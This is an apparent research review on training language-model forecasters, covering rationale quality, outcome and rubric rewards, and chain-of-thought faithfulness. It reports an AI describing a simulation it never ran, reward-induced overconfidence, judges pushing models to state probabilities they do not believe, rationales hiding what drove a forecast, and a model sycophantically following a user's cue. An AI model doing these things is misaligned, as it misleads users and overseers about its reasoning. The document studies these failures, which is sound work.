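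A harder version needed a computer simulation. Without being able to run code, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right method, described running the simulation, and gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. (The text is the provider's summary of the reasoning, so the full trace may differ.) When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and gave 27%. It described a sound method both times, but only got the 27% by using it. News articles rarely supply the probabilities that such a calculation needs, so a forecaster has to estimate them itself, as it does in systems that calculate the forecast by formula.

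## Whether better rationales come with more accurate forecasts

Outcomes can take months to arrive, so a developer might prefer to train a forecaster by rewarding good rationales. This can improve accuracy only if the rationales that score well tend to come with accurate forecasts. Human forecasters who write better rationales do tend to be more accurate, but the link is weak for any single forecast and is mostly useful for spotting bad ones. There is less evidence on language models, and it doesn't yet show a clear link. None of this evidence settles whether rationales reflect what drives the forecasts.

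### Sixty patterns in human rationales

The largest study, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), used 55,463 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, each with a rationale of at least ten words. The median rationale was 35 words long.

The researchers described sixty reasoning patterns, such as working out a base rate from past cases, oversimplifying, or relying on gut feeling. For each one, they predicted whether it would accompany better or worse forecasts. GPT-4o read each forecast and its rationale and scored every pattern 0 (absent), 1 (partial or mixed) or 2 (clear). The researchers used a regression to combine these scores into a single quality score, which they tested on forecasts left out of the regression.

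They measured accuracy against the crowd, using the median of the previous 11 forecasts on the same question:

accuracy = (crowd forecast − outcome)² − (forecast − outcome)²

If the crowd is at 60%, a forecaster says 80% and the event happens, the crowd's squared error minus the forecaster's is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. Comparing forecasters with the crowd keeps them from looking skilled just because they answered easy questions.

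The correlation between rationale quality and accuracy was 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters, averaged over at least ten questions per person in a season. With older methods, which mostly count types of words, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.39. For single forecasts, the best sign of accuracy was a rationale that pointed the same way as the probability, and the strongest sign of inaccuracy was extreme confidence. When a pattern clearly correlated with accuracy, the researchers had predicted the direction of the correlation more than 90% of the time.

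GPT-4o's training data may have included the outcomes of events from 2011 to 2015, which could have led it to give higher scores to people who were right. To check, Karvetski and colleagues applied the same regression to a newer study whose questions resolved in the summer of 2025, well after the training data ended. The correlations were almost as high, at 0.16 and 0.46, so exposure to the outcomes can't explain much of the result.

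A harder problem is that GPT-4o was given the probability as well as the text. It could have marked a 98% forecast as extremely confident because of the number alone, and extreme forecasts score worst when they are wrong. Some of the 0.19 may therefore reflect the forecast rather than the quality of the writing. Scoring the rationales again with the probabilities hidden would show how much.

The quality score also doesn't measure faithfulness. A forecaster who writes "I feel it's about 70%" may be reporting exactly where the number came from, but the rationale loses marks for relying on gut feeling. Another forecaster might choose 70% on instinct, then look up a base rate that supports it, and score well. Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that some rationales may be justifications written after the forecast was made.

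### What a correlation of 0.19 means for one forecast

Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in accuracy that the quality score accounts for, which is about 3.6%. Another way to read it is to pick two rationales at random and bet that the one with the higher score came with the more accurate forecast. If both measures were normally distributed, the chance of winning would be

½ + arcsin(r) / π

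For r = 0.19, that is 56%, only slightly better than tossing a coin. For r = 0.51, it is 67%.

Luck in the outcomes accounts for some of this weakness. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 30% while another says 50%. If the event happens, the first gets a Brier score of 0.49 and the second gets a better score of 0.25. A perfect judge of reasoning would always prefer the first forecaster, even though the second would score better 30% of the time. Luck limits other predictors too. In a comparison across seasons, people's accuracy in the previous season correlated at 0.13 with the accuracy of their single forecasts, while the quality score correlated at 0.16.

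The correlation is much higher for forecasters than for single forecasts partly because averaging over many forecasts removes much of the luck. The two correlations also use different accuracy measures. The measure for forecasters covers the whole life of a question and so rewards people who update their forecasts, while the measure for single forecasts uses only the first one. Diligence probably also explains part of the higher correlation, since a diligent person is likely to write careful rationales and do the research that makes forecasts accurate.

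In training, rewarding a model for the quality of its rationales helps only if its better-argued attempts at a question are also its more accurate ones. The published correlations don't separate this effect from differences between forecasters. In the comparison across seasons, a score based on a person's average rationale that season correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at 0.11, compared with 0.16 for a score based on the rationale for that particular forecast. The quality score may therefore partly reflect who wrote the rationale.

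The score also identified weak forecasts much better than strong ones. When the researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by quality, the lowest group did worse than the crowd by 0.13 on average and the third-lowest by 0.04. Accuracy rose by only 0.01 within the middle three groups and 0.02 within the top three. Choosing the forecasts with the best-scoring rationales did little to improve the crowd's median. A reward based on such a score might teach a model to avoid terrible arguments, but making decent arguments look excellent seems less likely to improve its forecasts.

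### What human readers prefer

In the tournament's last season, forecasters on a separate platform rated 5,190 of the rationales for usefulness, using a checklist of good forecasting practice. Their average ratings correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the quality score on the same rationales.

The ratings tracked length much more closely than accuracy. The square root of the word count correlated at 0.62 with the average rating but at −0.03 with accuracy. Length alone accounts for about 38% of the variance in the ratings, and accuracy for about half a percent. The raters sensibly preferred concrete facts and marked down oversimplified arguments, but they gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast in the data.

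This comparison is somewhat unfair to the raters. They saw only the text, so they couldn't notice when a forecast was more extreme than its argument. They also lacked the regression's training on the accuracy of forecasts in earlier seasons. The raters often disagreed too, with an average correlation of 0.33 between two people's ratings of the same rationales.

People were better judges of rationales in the newer study. Participants rated 42,809 rationales for how helpful they were in updating their own forecasts, and these ratings correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at 0.19, slightly above the 0.16 for the quality score. For the accuracy of forecasters, the quality score still had the higher correlation, at 0.46 against 0.33. But people still preferred longer rationales, and their ratings correlated at 0.53 with the square root of the word count. A model rewarded for high ratings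 from such readers could earn them by writing more, whatever its forecast was based on.

### From people to language models

Karvetski and colleagues studied only rationales written by people. A person who cites three similar cases has probably spent time finding them, and that research can improve the forecast. A language model can write the same sentence with little effort, using cases it looked up, remembered or invented. A prompt can also put a good pattern into every rationale, as Metaculus's prompt does with the status quo, and the pattern's presence then doesn't help distinguish good forecasts from bad ones.

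If the style itself improved forecasts, asking models to use it should help. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested prompts that told models to start from base rates, think in frequencies or reason step by step. Before correcting for the number of prompts tested, six prompts seemed to improve accuracy and one, written by a superforecaster, seemed to reduce it. The effects were small. A prompt that combined frequencies with step-by-step reasoning improved the Brier score by an estimated 0.008, from around 0.22. The models, which included o1 and Llama 3.1 405B, are now old, and Liptay and colleagues found a larger gain from forecasting advice with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Good advice can evidently help some models, but a model can also adopt the recommended style and still make much the same forecasts.

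Surveys of Metaculus bot builders suggest that accuracy often depends on things a rationale doesn't show. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a cap on extreme probabilities was the feature that best distinguished the stronger bots among the autumn 2025 winners, with a correlation of 0.48. Such a cap can lower a forecast from 99% to 95% without changing the argument for it. In the spring 2026 survey, *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, the strongest correlation was with using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast, at 0.42. That survey advises builders to work on research features more than on reasoning features. Both surveys compared a limited number of bots on many features, so some of the correlations will be flukes, and neither of the two reported here involves the quality of the rationales.

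Comparing different models has the same weakness as comparing different people. The judge in Yang and colleagues' study gave GPT-5 high marks for reasoning, but a more capable model will tend to write and forecast better even if its writing has no effect on its forecasts.

*Martingale Score* (2025) gives some evidence that the reasoning process is related to accuracy, using a measure that ignores writing style. The measure is based on the principle that a rational forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of its own next update. If a model that starts at 70% usually ends up higher after reasoning, and one that starts at 30% usually ends up lower, the reasoning is reinforcing the first guess instead of testing it. The more a model's reasoning did this, the worse its Brier scores tended to be. But the measure compares probabilities before and after reasoning over many questions,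 so it can't be used to judge a single rationale, and a persuasive rationale could accompany an update whether it reinforces the first guess or tests it.

### Reasoning errors and wrong forecasts

In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) manually checked 150 runs by advanced agents on 30 live Polymarket questions for reasoning errors, such as overstating the evidence or changing a probability without good reason. Runs with detected errors picked the correct outcome about as often as runs without them.

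Chai and colleagues conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning, and they use this to argue for rewarding the reasoning directly. But if these errors really made no difference to accuracy, training a model to avoid them wouldn't make it more accurate either. (The models they trained this way did become more accurate, so either such errors matter after all or the training also changed something else.)

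The audit is too small to show that errors are harmless. Suppose that half of the 150 runs contained errors and 70% of all runs were correct. If the runs were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy between runs with and without errors would be about 15 percentage points either way. But there are about five runs per question, and they all share one outcome, so a surprising outcome makes most of them wrong together, however good the reasoning. In the extreme case, where the runs on a question either all contain errors or all don't, and are all correct or all wrong, the margin is about 33 points. A study would need about 215 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.19.

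Picking the correct outcome is also a crude measure of accuracy. If an error lowers a forecast from 85% to 60% and the event happens, the agent still picked the correct outcome, but its Brier score worsens from 0.02 to 0.16. Agents may also be careless on easy questions, where they can make errors and still pick the correct outcome, and this would hide the harm that errors do on hard questions.

The result could also arise if the agents had settled on their forecasts before writing the arguments, because a flaw in the argument then couldn't make the forecast worse. This audit can't show whether the errors were too minor to affect the forecasts or the reasoning as a whole had little effect on them. Correcting the errors in the traces and letting the agents finish again would help to distinguish these explanations.

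Some reasoning errors can make a forecast much less accurate. One of the agents that Chai and colleagues trained had to forecast whether Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in the week of August 31, 2026. It found a reported high of $189.33 and put the probability at 98%. It then noticed that only prices after the prediction market's creation counted, so the earlier high might not qualify, and it lowered its forecast to 58% and eventually to 45%. The price didn't reach $188, so the revision cut the Brier score from 0.96 to 0.20. But the agent had also seen a market price that favoured No, so the closer reading of the rules may not have caused the whole change.

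### Judging the reasoning with hindsight

*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) scores the forecast, the evidence and the reasoning separately. The benchmark has 345 questions with known answers. For each question, an agent gets a simulated date, usually halfway between the question's start and its resolution, and can search only articles published before that date. The agent gives a probability and its sources, and in some settings also builds a graph of dated events and the causal links between them.

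Another AI agent, which knows the outcome, compiles a record of what led to it. The researchers then calculate two scores:

source precision = cited sources that are also in the record / all cited sources

key-event recall = key events that appear in the agent's graph / all key events

The key events are the five rated in the record as having the most impact on the outcome. An event in the agent's graph counts as matching a key event if their descriptions are similar and their dates are within seven days of each other.

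The table covers 525 model-question pairs across six models, excluding pairs where the question opened before the model's training data ended. In the last two columns, the first figure is for correct forecasts and the second for incorrect ones.

| What the agent could use | Accuracy | Key-event recall | Source precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what it learned in training | 58.7% | – | – |
| A causal graph, without search | 56.6% | 5.1% / 4.7% | – |
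| Search, without a graph | 68.8% | – | 63.7% / 61.5% |
| Search and a graph | 64.4% | 10.8% / 8.0% | 62.6% / 48.0% |
| Search and a graph, one day before resolution | 74.7% | 15.0% / 12.9% | 70.1% / 64.8% |

Search improved accuracy by about 10 points, but all six models were less accurate when they also built a graph than when they only searched. Chi and colleagues suggest that the agents can find relevant events but have trouble turning them into a probability. Another possible explanation is that the probability didn't depend on the graph. Deleting an important event from a finished graph and asking for the forecast again would test this.

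When agents searched and built a graph, correct forecasts had better scores than wrong ones, but the gap in recall was tiny. Out of five key events, agents found an average of 0.54 when they were correct and 0.40 when they were wrong. The gap in source precision was larger, at 14.6 points, but it was only 2.2 points when agents searched without building a graph. It also varied between models, from 29.1 points for Gemini 3 Pro to −3.6 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. An agent that cites nothing gets a precision of zero, so a few failed runs could account for part of the gap.

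The bigger problem is that records compiled in hindsight favour forecasters who were right. Suppose an agent gives a merger a 30% chance because regulators have blocked similar deals, and the regulators then approve it. The record will probably focus on the events that led to approval and may omit the agent's sources on blocked deals. The agent then loses marks for both its forecast and its evidence, although 30% may have been the best estimate at the time. Records can include events that made the outcome less likely, but in one printed example, about the Starship rocket, all 17 events favoured what happened.

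Agents also lose recall for missing events that hadn't happened yet. An agent forecasting from the halfway point could include a later event only by predicting its date to within a week. This probably explains some of the rise in average recall, from 9.8% to 14.4%, when agents could search until the day before resolution.

The records contain many mistakes. Human annotators accepted 68.3% of the 492 events they reviewed. They rejected 23.0% because the event was invented, had the wrong date or didn't match its source, and left the rest unresolved. Chi and colleagues also compared the records with prices on Polymarket. On 75.3% of 81 questions, the events in the record pushed in the same overall direction as the price. This is weaker support than it seems, because a market's price ends up near 0 or 100% in line with the outcome, so any account written to explain the outcome should usually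 agree with the price. For individual events, the agreement was only 59.7%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Hindsight is still a fair way to catch some faults, such as an invented source or an important available article that the agent missed, but it is a poor way to judge how the agent weighed the evidence. Chai and colleagues avoid this problem by using a judge that never sees the outcome, but such a judge may give higher scores to arguments that sound careful, as human raters did to longer ones. A fairer hindsight test would count only events from before the forecast date and have someone who doesn't know the outcome choose the important ones. A forecast that turned out wrong could then still get full marks for its evidence.

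## What happens when training rewards good rationales

Developers can reward a forecaster based on how its forecasts turn out, or on how well a judge thinks it researched and reasoned. Outcome rewards have made forecasts more accurate in several studies, but they don't directly reward true rationales. Forecasts also improved in the main experiment with a judge, though it is unclear how much of that was due to the judge. A judge's reward can also lead the model to state a probability it doesn't believe. To get more faithful rationales, developers probably need to reward faithfulness itself, which has worked fairly well on tasks other than forecasting.

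### Rewarding only the forecast

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, gave a 14-billion-parameter model Polymarket questions with news headlines from before the forecast date, and rewarded each forecast with its negative Brier score. Most of the roughly 100,000 training questions came from an automatic question generator. On 1,265 later questions, seven runs combined had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the model before training and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices. Some of the gain probably comes from combining runs.

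Training on this reward changes the text as well as the probability. The model answers each question several times, and the training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for that question. Suppose four answers give probabilities of 50, 60, 70 and 80%, and the event happens. Their rewards are −0.25, −0.16, −0.09 and −0.04, which average −0.135. The 80% answer is 0.095 above the average, so everything the model wrote in it becomes more likely, including any sentence that had no effect on the probability. If the event doesn't happen, the text of the 50% answer becomes more likely instead.

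Over many questions, this should favour reasoning that improves forecasts. But it doesn't correct a rationale that gives a false account of where a good probability came from, or penalise one that leaves out a market price.

Training can also make the text incoherent. With one training algorithm, the model began switching between Chinese and English mid-sentence and writing nonsensical fragments. Turtel and colleagues added a scorer that deducts reward for gibberish, stray foreign text or a missing explanation, and can add a bonus for a good explanation. So the reward in their larger runs didn't depend only on outcomes. They don't report what the bonus did by itself, or whether the explanations became more faithful.

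Another algorithm made the model overconfident, with 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. On whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, its rationale described the probability as "almost zero" and its forecast was exactly 0. The cause was probably a step that divides each reward by the spread of rewards for that question. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and two runs forecast 90% and 100%. Under the Brier score, the 100% run does better by 0.01 if the event happens and worse by 0.19 if it doesn't, so the honest forecast of 90% does better on average. After the division, though, the better run gets +1 and the worse run gets −1 regardless of the size of the gap. The 100% run therefore gets +1 nine times in ten, and training can reinforce its overconfident forecast.

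Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, did not use this division. They built OpenForesight, the dataset from which Sarfati and colleagues took their removal questions, and trained models to give a short answer and a probability that it is correct. Their 8-billion-parameter model was competitive with much larger commercial models in accuracy and calibration. They chose short-answer questions partly because a model that reasons badly will still get about half of Yes or No questions right, and training reinforces the bad reasoning when it does.

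Even the choice of scoring rule affects how much a model writes. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B with five proper scoring rules and tested each version on 965 questions. Two of the five, the beta rules, give extra weight to certain errors, one to those at low probabilities and the other to those near 50%.

| Reward used in training | Brier score | Calibration error | Average output (tokens) |
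|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta, low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta, near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

These rewards did not depend on the reasoning, yet the longest outputs were about seven times as long as the shortest. The Brier and logarithmic versions were equally accurate, although one produced more than twice as much text as the other. The shorter text may leave out padding, or it may leave out considerations that still affect the probability. The main results don't show which, because they cover accuracy and calibration but not faithfulness. The comparison also uses mostly one training run per rule, and another run might produce different lengths.

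Running the evidence removal test on a model before and after outcome training would show whether its rationales had become more or less faithful. The test would be harder with newer systems like the one in *Do Your Own Research* (2026), which applies the Brier reward to an agent that runs its own searches. Training can change both which evidence such an agent finds and how it uses that evidence.

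### The case for judging the reasoning

Lee, Yang and colleagues argue in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) that outcome rewards are too easy to earn in forecasting. A forecaster can earn a higher reward by moving its probability towards 0 or 100%, even if its research doesn't support the move, whereas a model rarely gets a hard maths problem right without sound intermediate steps.

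When a model sees each question only once, the Brier score penalizes unjustified confidence on average. But a model that trains on too few questions, or repeats them, can learn that a particular event happened. Its best answer to that question is then 100%, which it can give without any reasoning. Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once for this reason.

Lee and colleagues propose having a language model judge the reasoning, perhaps after training it on experts' choices between pairs of rationales. They also suggest asking related questions, such as whether a candidate will lead the polls in October as well as whether the candidate will win. This second idea seems safer because it reduces the role of luck and still bases the reward on what happened, not on how the reasoning reads. A model that guesses at random has a 1 in 16 chance of getting four independent yes-or-no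 questions right.

Training on market prices is another way to reduce the noise. If the true probability is 70%, a single outcome misses it by either 30 or 70 points, while a market price might miss it by 5 or 10. But a forecaster that learns only from market prices will have trouble beating them, so Lee and colleagues recommend using both prices and outcomes.

An older approach trains a model to imitate good rationales. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 on GPT-3.5 rationales that led to correct answers. Compared with training on the answers alone, this lowered accuracy on 11 of 18 tasks but improved calibration on 12. Accuracy rose by more than 40 percentage points on the maths tasks, where the answers depend heavily on intermediate steps. None of the tasks was forecasting, and the models are old, but the results are a reason not to assume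 that learning to write good rationales always improves answers.

### How a judge can distort the probability

Suppose a developer adds a judge's score R(p) to the outcome reward, with weight k:

reward = −(p − y)² + kR(p)

Here p is the stated probability and y is the outcome, 1 or 0. If the model's true belief is q, its expected reward is

−q(1 − q) − (p − q)² + kR(p)

The best report is where the slope of this expression is zero:

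p = q + kR′(p)/2

R′(p) is the rate at which the judge's score rises with the stated probability. Suppose the model's actual estimate is 70%, R′ is always 1, and k is 0.1. The reward is then highest when the stated probability is 75%, which worsens the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.2125.

That loss is small, but it grows with the square of the weight. With k = 0.3, the best report is 85% and the loss is 0.0225, about the same size as the improvement from outcome training in the two studies by Turtel and colleagues.

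A judge of rationales can unintentionally favour some probabilities over others. Forecasts will move away from 50% if decisive rationales get better marks, and towards 50% if cautious ones do. If the judge's preference is the same on every question, a developer can measure the resulting bias by comparing forecasts with outcomes, then correct for it. A preference that varies with the topic or the style of the text would be much harder to correct.

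If R ignores p and depends only on the text, the model's best report is still its actual belief. But that belief may become less accurate, because training also rewards effort spent on raising the judge's score. With k = 0.1, a change that raises the judge's score by 0.2 adds 0.02 to the reward, which more than offsets a Brier score that is 0.015 worse. The model might stop searching early and use the remaining space to discuss alternatives it has no evidence about. Human raters' preference for long rationales suggests that a judge could reward this extra text.

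Some extra rewards don't create this conflict. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models that give an answer and a confidence in it. The reward was one point for a correct answer, minus the squared error of the confidence. If the answer has a chance c of being right and the model states a confidence s, the expected reward is

c² − (s − c)²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence equals the true chance that its answer is correct. This maximum rises with that chance, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. On questions that require combining several facts, a model trained with this reward had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers. Their accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%, respectively).

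The proof holds only if the penalty has a limit. With a logarithmic penalty, which has no limit, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.19. That is less than the 0 earned by an answer that is certain to be wrong and is given with zero confidence.

The formula may also explain why Chandak and colleagues found that the same score discouraged exploration on hard questions when it was the whole reward. Replacing an answer that has a 5% chance of being right with one that has a 10% chance adds only 0.0075 to the expected reward. With an extra point for each correct answer, the gain would be 0.0575. They settled on a reward that combines accuracy with the score, since rewarding accuracy alone made calibration worse.

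### A rubric that never uses the outcome

Chai and colleagues dropped the outcome from the reward. Their forecaster searches the web and, after each line of inquiry, updates a notebook with its current probabilities, its reasons, the evidence, its past searches and what to look up next. The software then deletes the raw search results, and the forecaster continues from the question and the notebook. This divides a run into segments, usually about five.

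A second model, GLM-5.2, scores each segment without access to the outcome. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points on each of fifteen criteria, three for each of five dimensions.

| Dimension | What earns high marks |
|---|---|
| Search | Looking for facts that could change the forecast, and stopping when results repeat |
| Evidence | Using current, reliable sources, and not counting repeated reports as independent |
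| Inference | Separating facts from assumptions, and considering the main competing scenario |
| Probability | Giving a number that fits the evidence, has an anchor such as a base rate or market price, and changes in proportion to new information |
| History | Keeping conflicts and uncertainty in the notebook, and not overstating or inventing evidence |

The reward is the number of marks earned divided by the 30 possible, unless the judge finds a serious fault, in which case it is −1 regardless of the marks. Serious faults are fabricated facts, a distorted notebook, answering about the wrong event or date, using a leaked outcome, and giving invalid probabilities. A segment with 23 marks earns 0.77, but a single fabricated fact would reduce its reward to −1, which is a larger drop than going from full marks to none.

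The rubric covers the probability as well as the text, so the judge's preferences can affect the forecast, and the reward has no Brier term to pull it back towards the model's belief. However, only three of the fifteen criteria concern the probability, and each has three possible marks, so a wide range of probabilities would often earn the same reward.

The researchers first trained Qwen3.6, a 35-billion-parameter model, to imitate 4,730 segments that used the notebook properly. GLM-5.2 had screened these for invented facts and similar errors, but the selection did not consider whether the forecasts were right. The researchers then used the rubric to train the model on 680 questions with two algorithms. GRPO compares several runs on the same question, as in the example above, while PPO compares each reward with a prediction from a second network. For comparison, they trained the original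 model in a plain harness, software that keeps all the search results in one growing prompt. In that version, the judge gave one score for the whole run.

| Harness | Training | ForecastBench Brier score | Polymarket-Sim Brier score | Polymarket-Sim accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 0.198 | 0.221 | 69.8% |
| Plain | Rubric, PPO | 0.197 | 0.238 | 65.1% |
| Plain | Rubric, GRPO | 0.179 | 0.162 | 73.8% |
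| Notebook | None | – | 0.193 | 71.4% |
| Notebook | Imitation | 0.192 | 0.162 | 77.8% |
| Notebook | Imitation, then rubric, PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 | 77.0% |
| Notebook | Imitation, then rubric, GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 | 77.0% |

Polymarket-Sim is the researchers' own set of questions that resolve within days. Market prices had a Brier score of 0.134 on it, and the scores for rubric training in the plain harness are calculated from their reported gaps to that figure.

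The best result is the fall from 0.192 to 0.151 on ForecastBench, when PPO training followed imitation. The trained model also beat GPT-5.5 and other much larger models, and on Polymarket-Sim it beat GLM-5.2 (0.174), so it wasn't simply learning to copy its judge's forecasts. It remained willing to be confident as well. All 26 of its Polymarket-Sim forecasts with a confidence above 90% were right. (If each had a 95% chance of being right, that would happen about a quarter of the time.)

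### How much of the gain came from the rubric

The contribution of rubric training differed between the two sets of questions. On ForecastBench, the notebook and imitation together improved the score by only 0.006, and rubric training with PPO added another 0.041. On Polymarket-Sim, the score improved by 0.074 in total, but 0.059 of that came before rubric training began. On a third benchmark, FutureX, one measure was the same after PPO training as after imitation, and the other was slightly lower.

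Chai and colleagues conclude that rubric training is effective because it scores each segment. PPO's results fit this conclusion, since a single score per run left the ForecastBench result almost unchanged and lowered accuracy on Polymarket-Sim. But GRPO improved the ForecastBench score more with one score per run (0.019) than with segment scores (0.016). On Polymarket-Sim, it improved the Brier score by 0.059 in the plain harness and by 0.002 after imitation. PPO may have failed in the plain harness because its second network had to predict the judge's score for a very long run. GRPO avoids this problem by comparing runs with one another.

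The segment and plain versions also differ in more than their scoring. The segment versions used the notebook and started from the model that had already learned by imitation, while the plain versions started from the original model. The researchers could have isolated the effect of segment scoring by training the imitation model in the notebook harness with one score per run.

There are only 229 ForecastBench questions and 126 Polymarket-Sim questions, so many of the differences could be due to chance. PPO's drop in accuracy in the plain harness, from 69.8% to 65.1%, is a difference of six questions. If the difference between two models' squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions (an illustrative figure), the 95% margin of error on the gap between their Brier scores is about 0.026 on ForecastBench and 0.035 on Polymarket-Sim. The 0.041 gain from PPO would exceed both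 margins, and the 0.015 gain would fall within both. Both margins would be wider if some questions are related, and the table reports only one trained model for each condition.

The researchers tried rubric training in the hope that it would work better than outcome training. It may well have helped, but the results can't show that it works better, because the main tables don't include a version trained on outcomes with the same model, harness and questions. The clearest advantage of rubric training is speed, since the judge can score a run immediately.

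The rubric-trained models also wrote more, averaging 47,100 tokens with PPO and 51,500 with GRPO, up from 41,400 after imitation, although the judge is instructed not to reward length. Some of the extra writing may be useful work. But between the first and last notebook entries in its ForecastBench runs, the GRPO model's average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9% without any improvement in accuracy (its Brier score went from 0.176 to 0.183).

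### Whether the rubric makes rationales more faithful

Chai and colleagues didn't test faithfulness. Their judge compares the rationale with the search results, so it can detect an invented source or an overstated claim, but not whether a genuine source affected the forecast. A rationale could therefore get a perfect score even if the model had determined its probability before writing it. More generally, training a model on scores of its reasoning text can make that text less informative, because the model may learn to leave out whatever lowers the score.

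The rubric could still help, because it accepts a market price as an anchor if the forecaster identifies it. This gives the model a reason to disclose an influence that rationales might otherwise omit. In one example, the GRPO model first put the chance that a character would say "Leprechaun" in a television episode at 4%, because the word is uncommon. It then found that a central character was half leprechaun and that the market price strongly favoured Yes. It explicitly used the price and raised its forecast to 94%, and the question resolved Yes. The researchers chose this single case, so it doesn't show that the training made such disclosures more common.

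The forecaster's notebook is also the only way an article can influence later segments once the software has deleted it. But the notebook includes the current probability, so an article that changed that number can still influence the forecast even if the notes don't mention the article.

The notebook has a field for how strongly each conclusion moves the forecast and in which direction. Researchers could test whether these labels are faithful by deleting a conclusion marked as having high influence, letting the forecaster continue, and comparing the shift in the forecast with the shift after deleting one marked as low. Running this test before and after rubric training would show whether the labels had become more accurate or only more plausible.

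### When a rubric can replace the outcome

Chai and colleagues also prove a theorem in favour of scoring segments. If the rubric is calibrated to outcomes, training on it pushes the model in the same direction on average as training on the final result, but with less noise. Calibrated has a demanding meaning here. The score for a segment must equal the change in the expected final reward:

ideal score = expected reward after the segment − expected reward before it

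Suppose the final reward is the negative Brier score, and a forecaster's expected reward is −0.20 before a search and −0.17 after it. The ideal score for that search is the difference, 0.03. A careful search that finds nothing should get 0, and one that finds a convincing but false report should get a negative score.

The theorem is useful because outcomes are noisy. Even a perfect forecaster's Brier score on an event with a 70% chance has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so an improvement of 0.03 is hard to detect. A judge who could recognise the improvement directly would provide a much better signal.

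But the actual rubric gives between 0 and 1 for good practice, so a careful search that finds nothing could score close to 1, and so could a careful reading of a false report. The appendix extends the result to imperfect rubrics whose errors are small enough, but it doesn't estimate this rubric's errors. They may not be small, because the researchers' own audit found that reasoning errors made little difference to whether forecasts were right. The training questions have since resolved, so it should be possible to check whether segments with higher marks improved the forecast more.

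UniPat AI, the company behind the forecasting system Echo, also rewards reasoning. BriefGlance's *AI Super-Forecaster* describes its "Train-on-Future" method, which generates questions about events that haven't happened yet and rewards high-quality reasoning about them. Because the outcomes aren't known yet, they can't leak into the training. According to Chai and colleagues, Echo selects its rubrics separately for each subject area, and the website ohsem.me reports that a system called Automated Rubric Search extracts the reasoning patterns. BriefGlance and ohsem.me both relay the company's own account.

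If that search keeps the criteria that went with accurate forecasts in the past, its rubric should come closer to satisfying the theorem's assumption than one that researchers write from their own judgment. But the criteria might stop going with accuracy during training, because a criterion no longer identifies good forecasts once the model has learned to meet it every time. The search would have to keep checking its criteria against new outcomes.

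*FutureWorld* (2026) objects that Echo's approach rewards a proxy for what the developer wants. Its own system also forecasts live questions, but waits for the outcomes and uses them as the reward. This is slower and noisier, but a model can't raise its average reward by writing better prose about the same forecast. Combining the two seems sensible, using a rubric to catch invented evidence and outcomes to reward the probability.

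### Rewarding faithfulness itself

A developer who wants faithful rationales can reward those that help an observer predict what the model would do with different evidence. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried this on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, logic, ethics and law. They ran the model on each question with and without an added cue, such as the user's opinion. Another language model read the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicted the model's answer without the cue. The reasoning had to make it clear if the cue had changed the answer, and not attribute the answer to the cue otherwise.

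When the observer predicted wrongly, the model rewrote its own reasoning up to ten times to be explicit about the cue. Training then made the successful versions more likely and the misleading ones less likely. On the logic questions, the share of cue-driven answers the observer could identify rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. The improvement carried over to kinds of cue the model hadn't seen in training. Instructions alone were much less effective, even when the prompt described the test.

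The training didn't stop the model from following the cues, and Hase and Potts didn't intend it to. In one example, a user describes eating the last donut after a spouse had claimed it, and suggests this was fine. Before training, the model agreed and gave its own reasons. After training, it gave the same answer, but wrote that the behaviour was inconsiderate, that it would normally say so, and that it would adjust its answer to match the user's view.

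Rewriting was about five times faster than only rewarding the runs that happened to be faithful, and it did better on new kinds of cue. Reward alone lengthened the reasoning from 137 to 187 words on average, while rewriting left it at 133, so faithful reasoning doesn't have to be long.

The method was much weaker in two respects that matter for forecasting. First, when the test used ordinary related questions instead of planted cues, the observer's accuracy rose by only about 2 percentage points. On two of the four datasets, that gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better reasoning text. Second, the method helped little with cues against an answer, and forecasters constantly read evidence against an outcome. On a combined measure of hits and false alarms, the score rose from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues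 that counted against one. However, the cues included labels marking an option as incorrect, and models may acknowledge a news report of a failed negotiation more readily than such a label.

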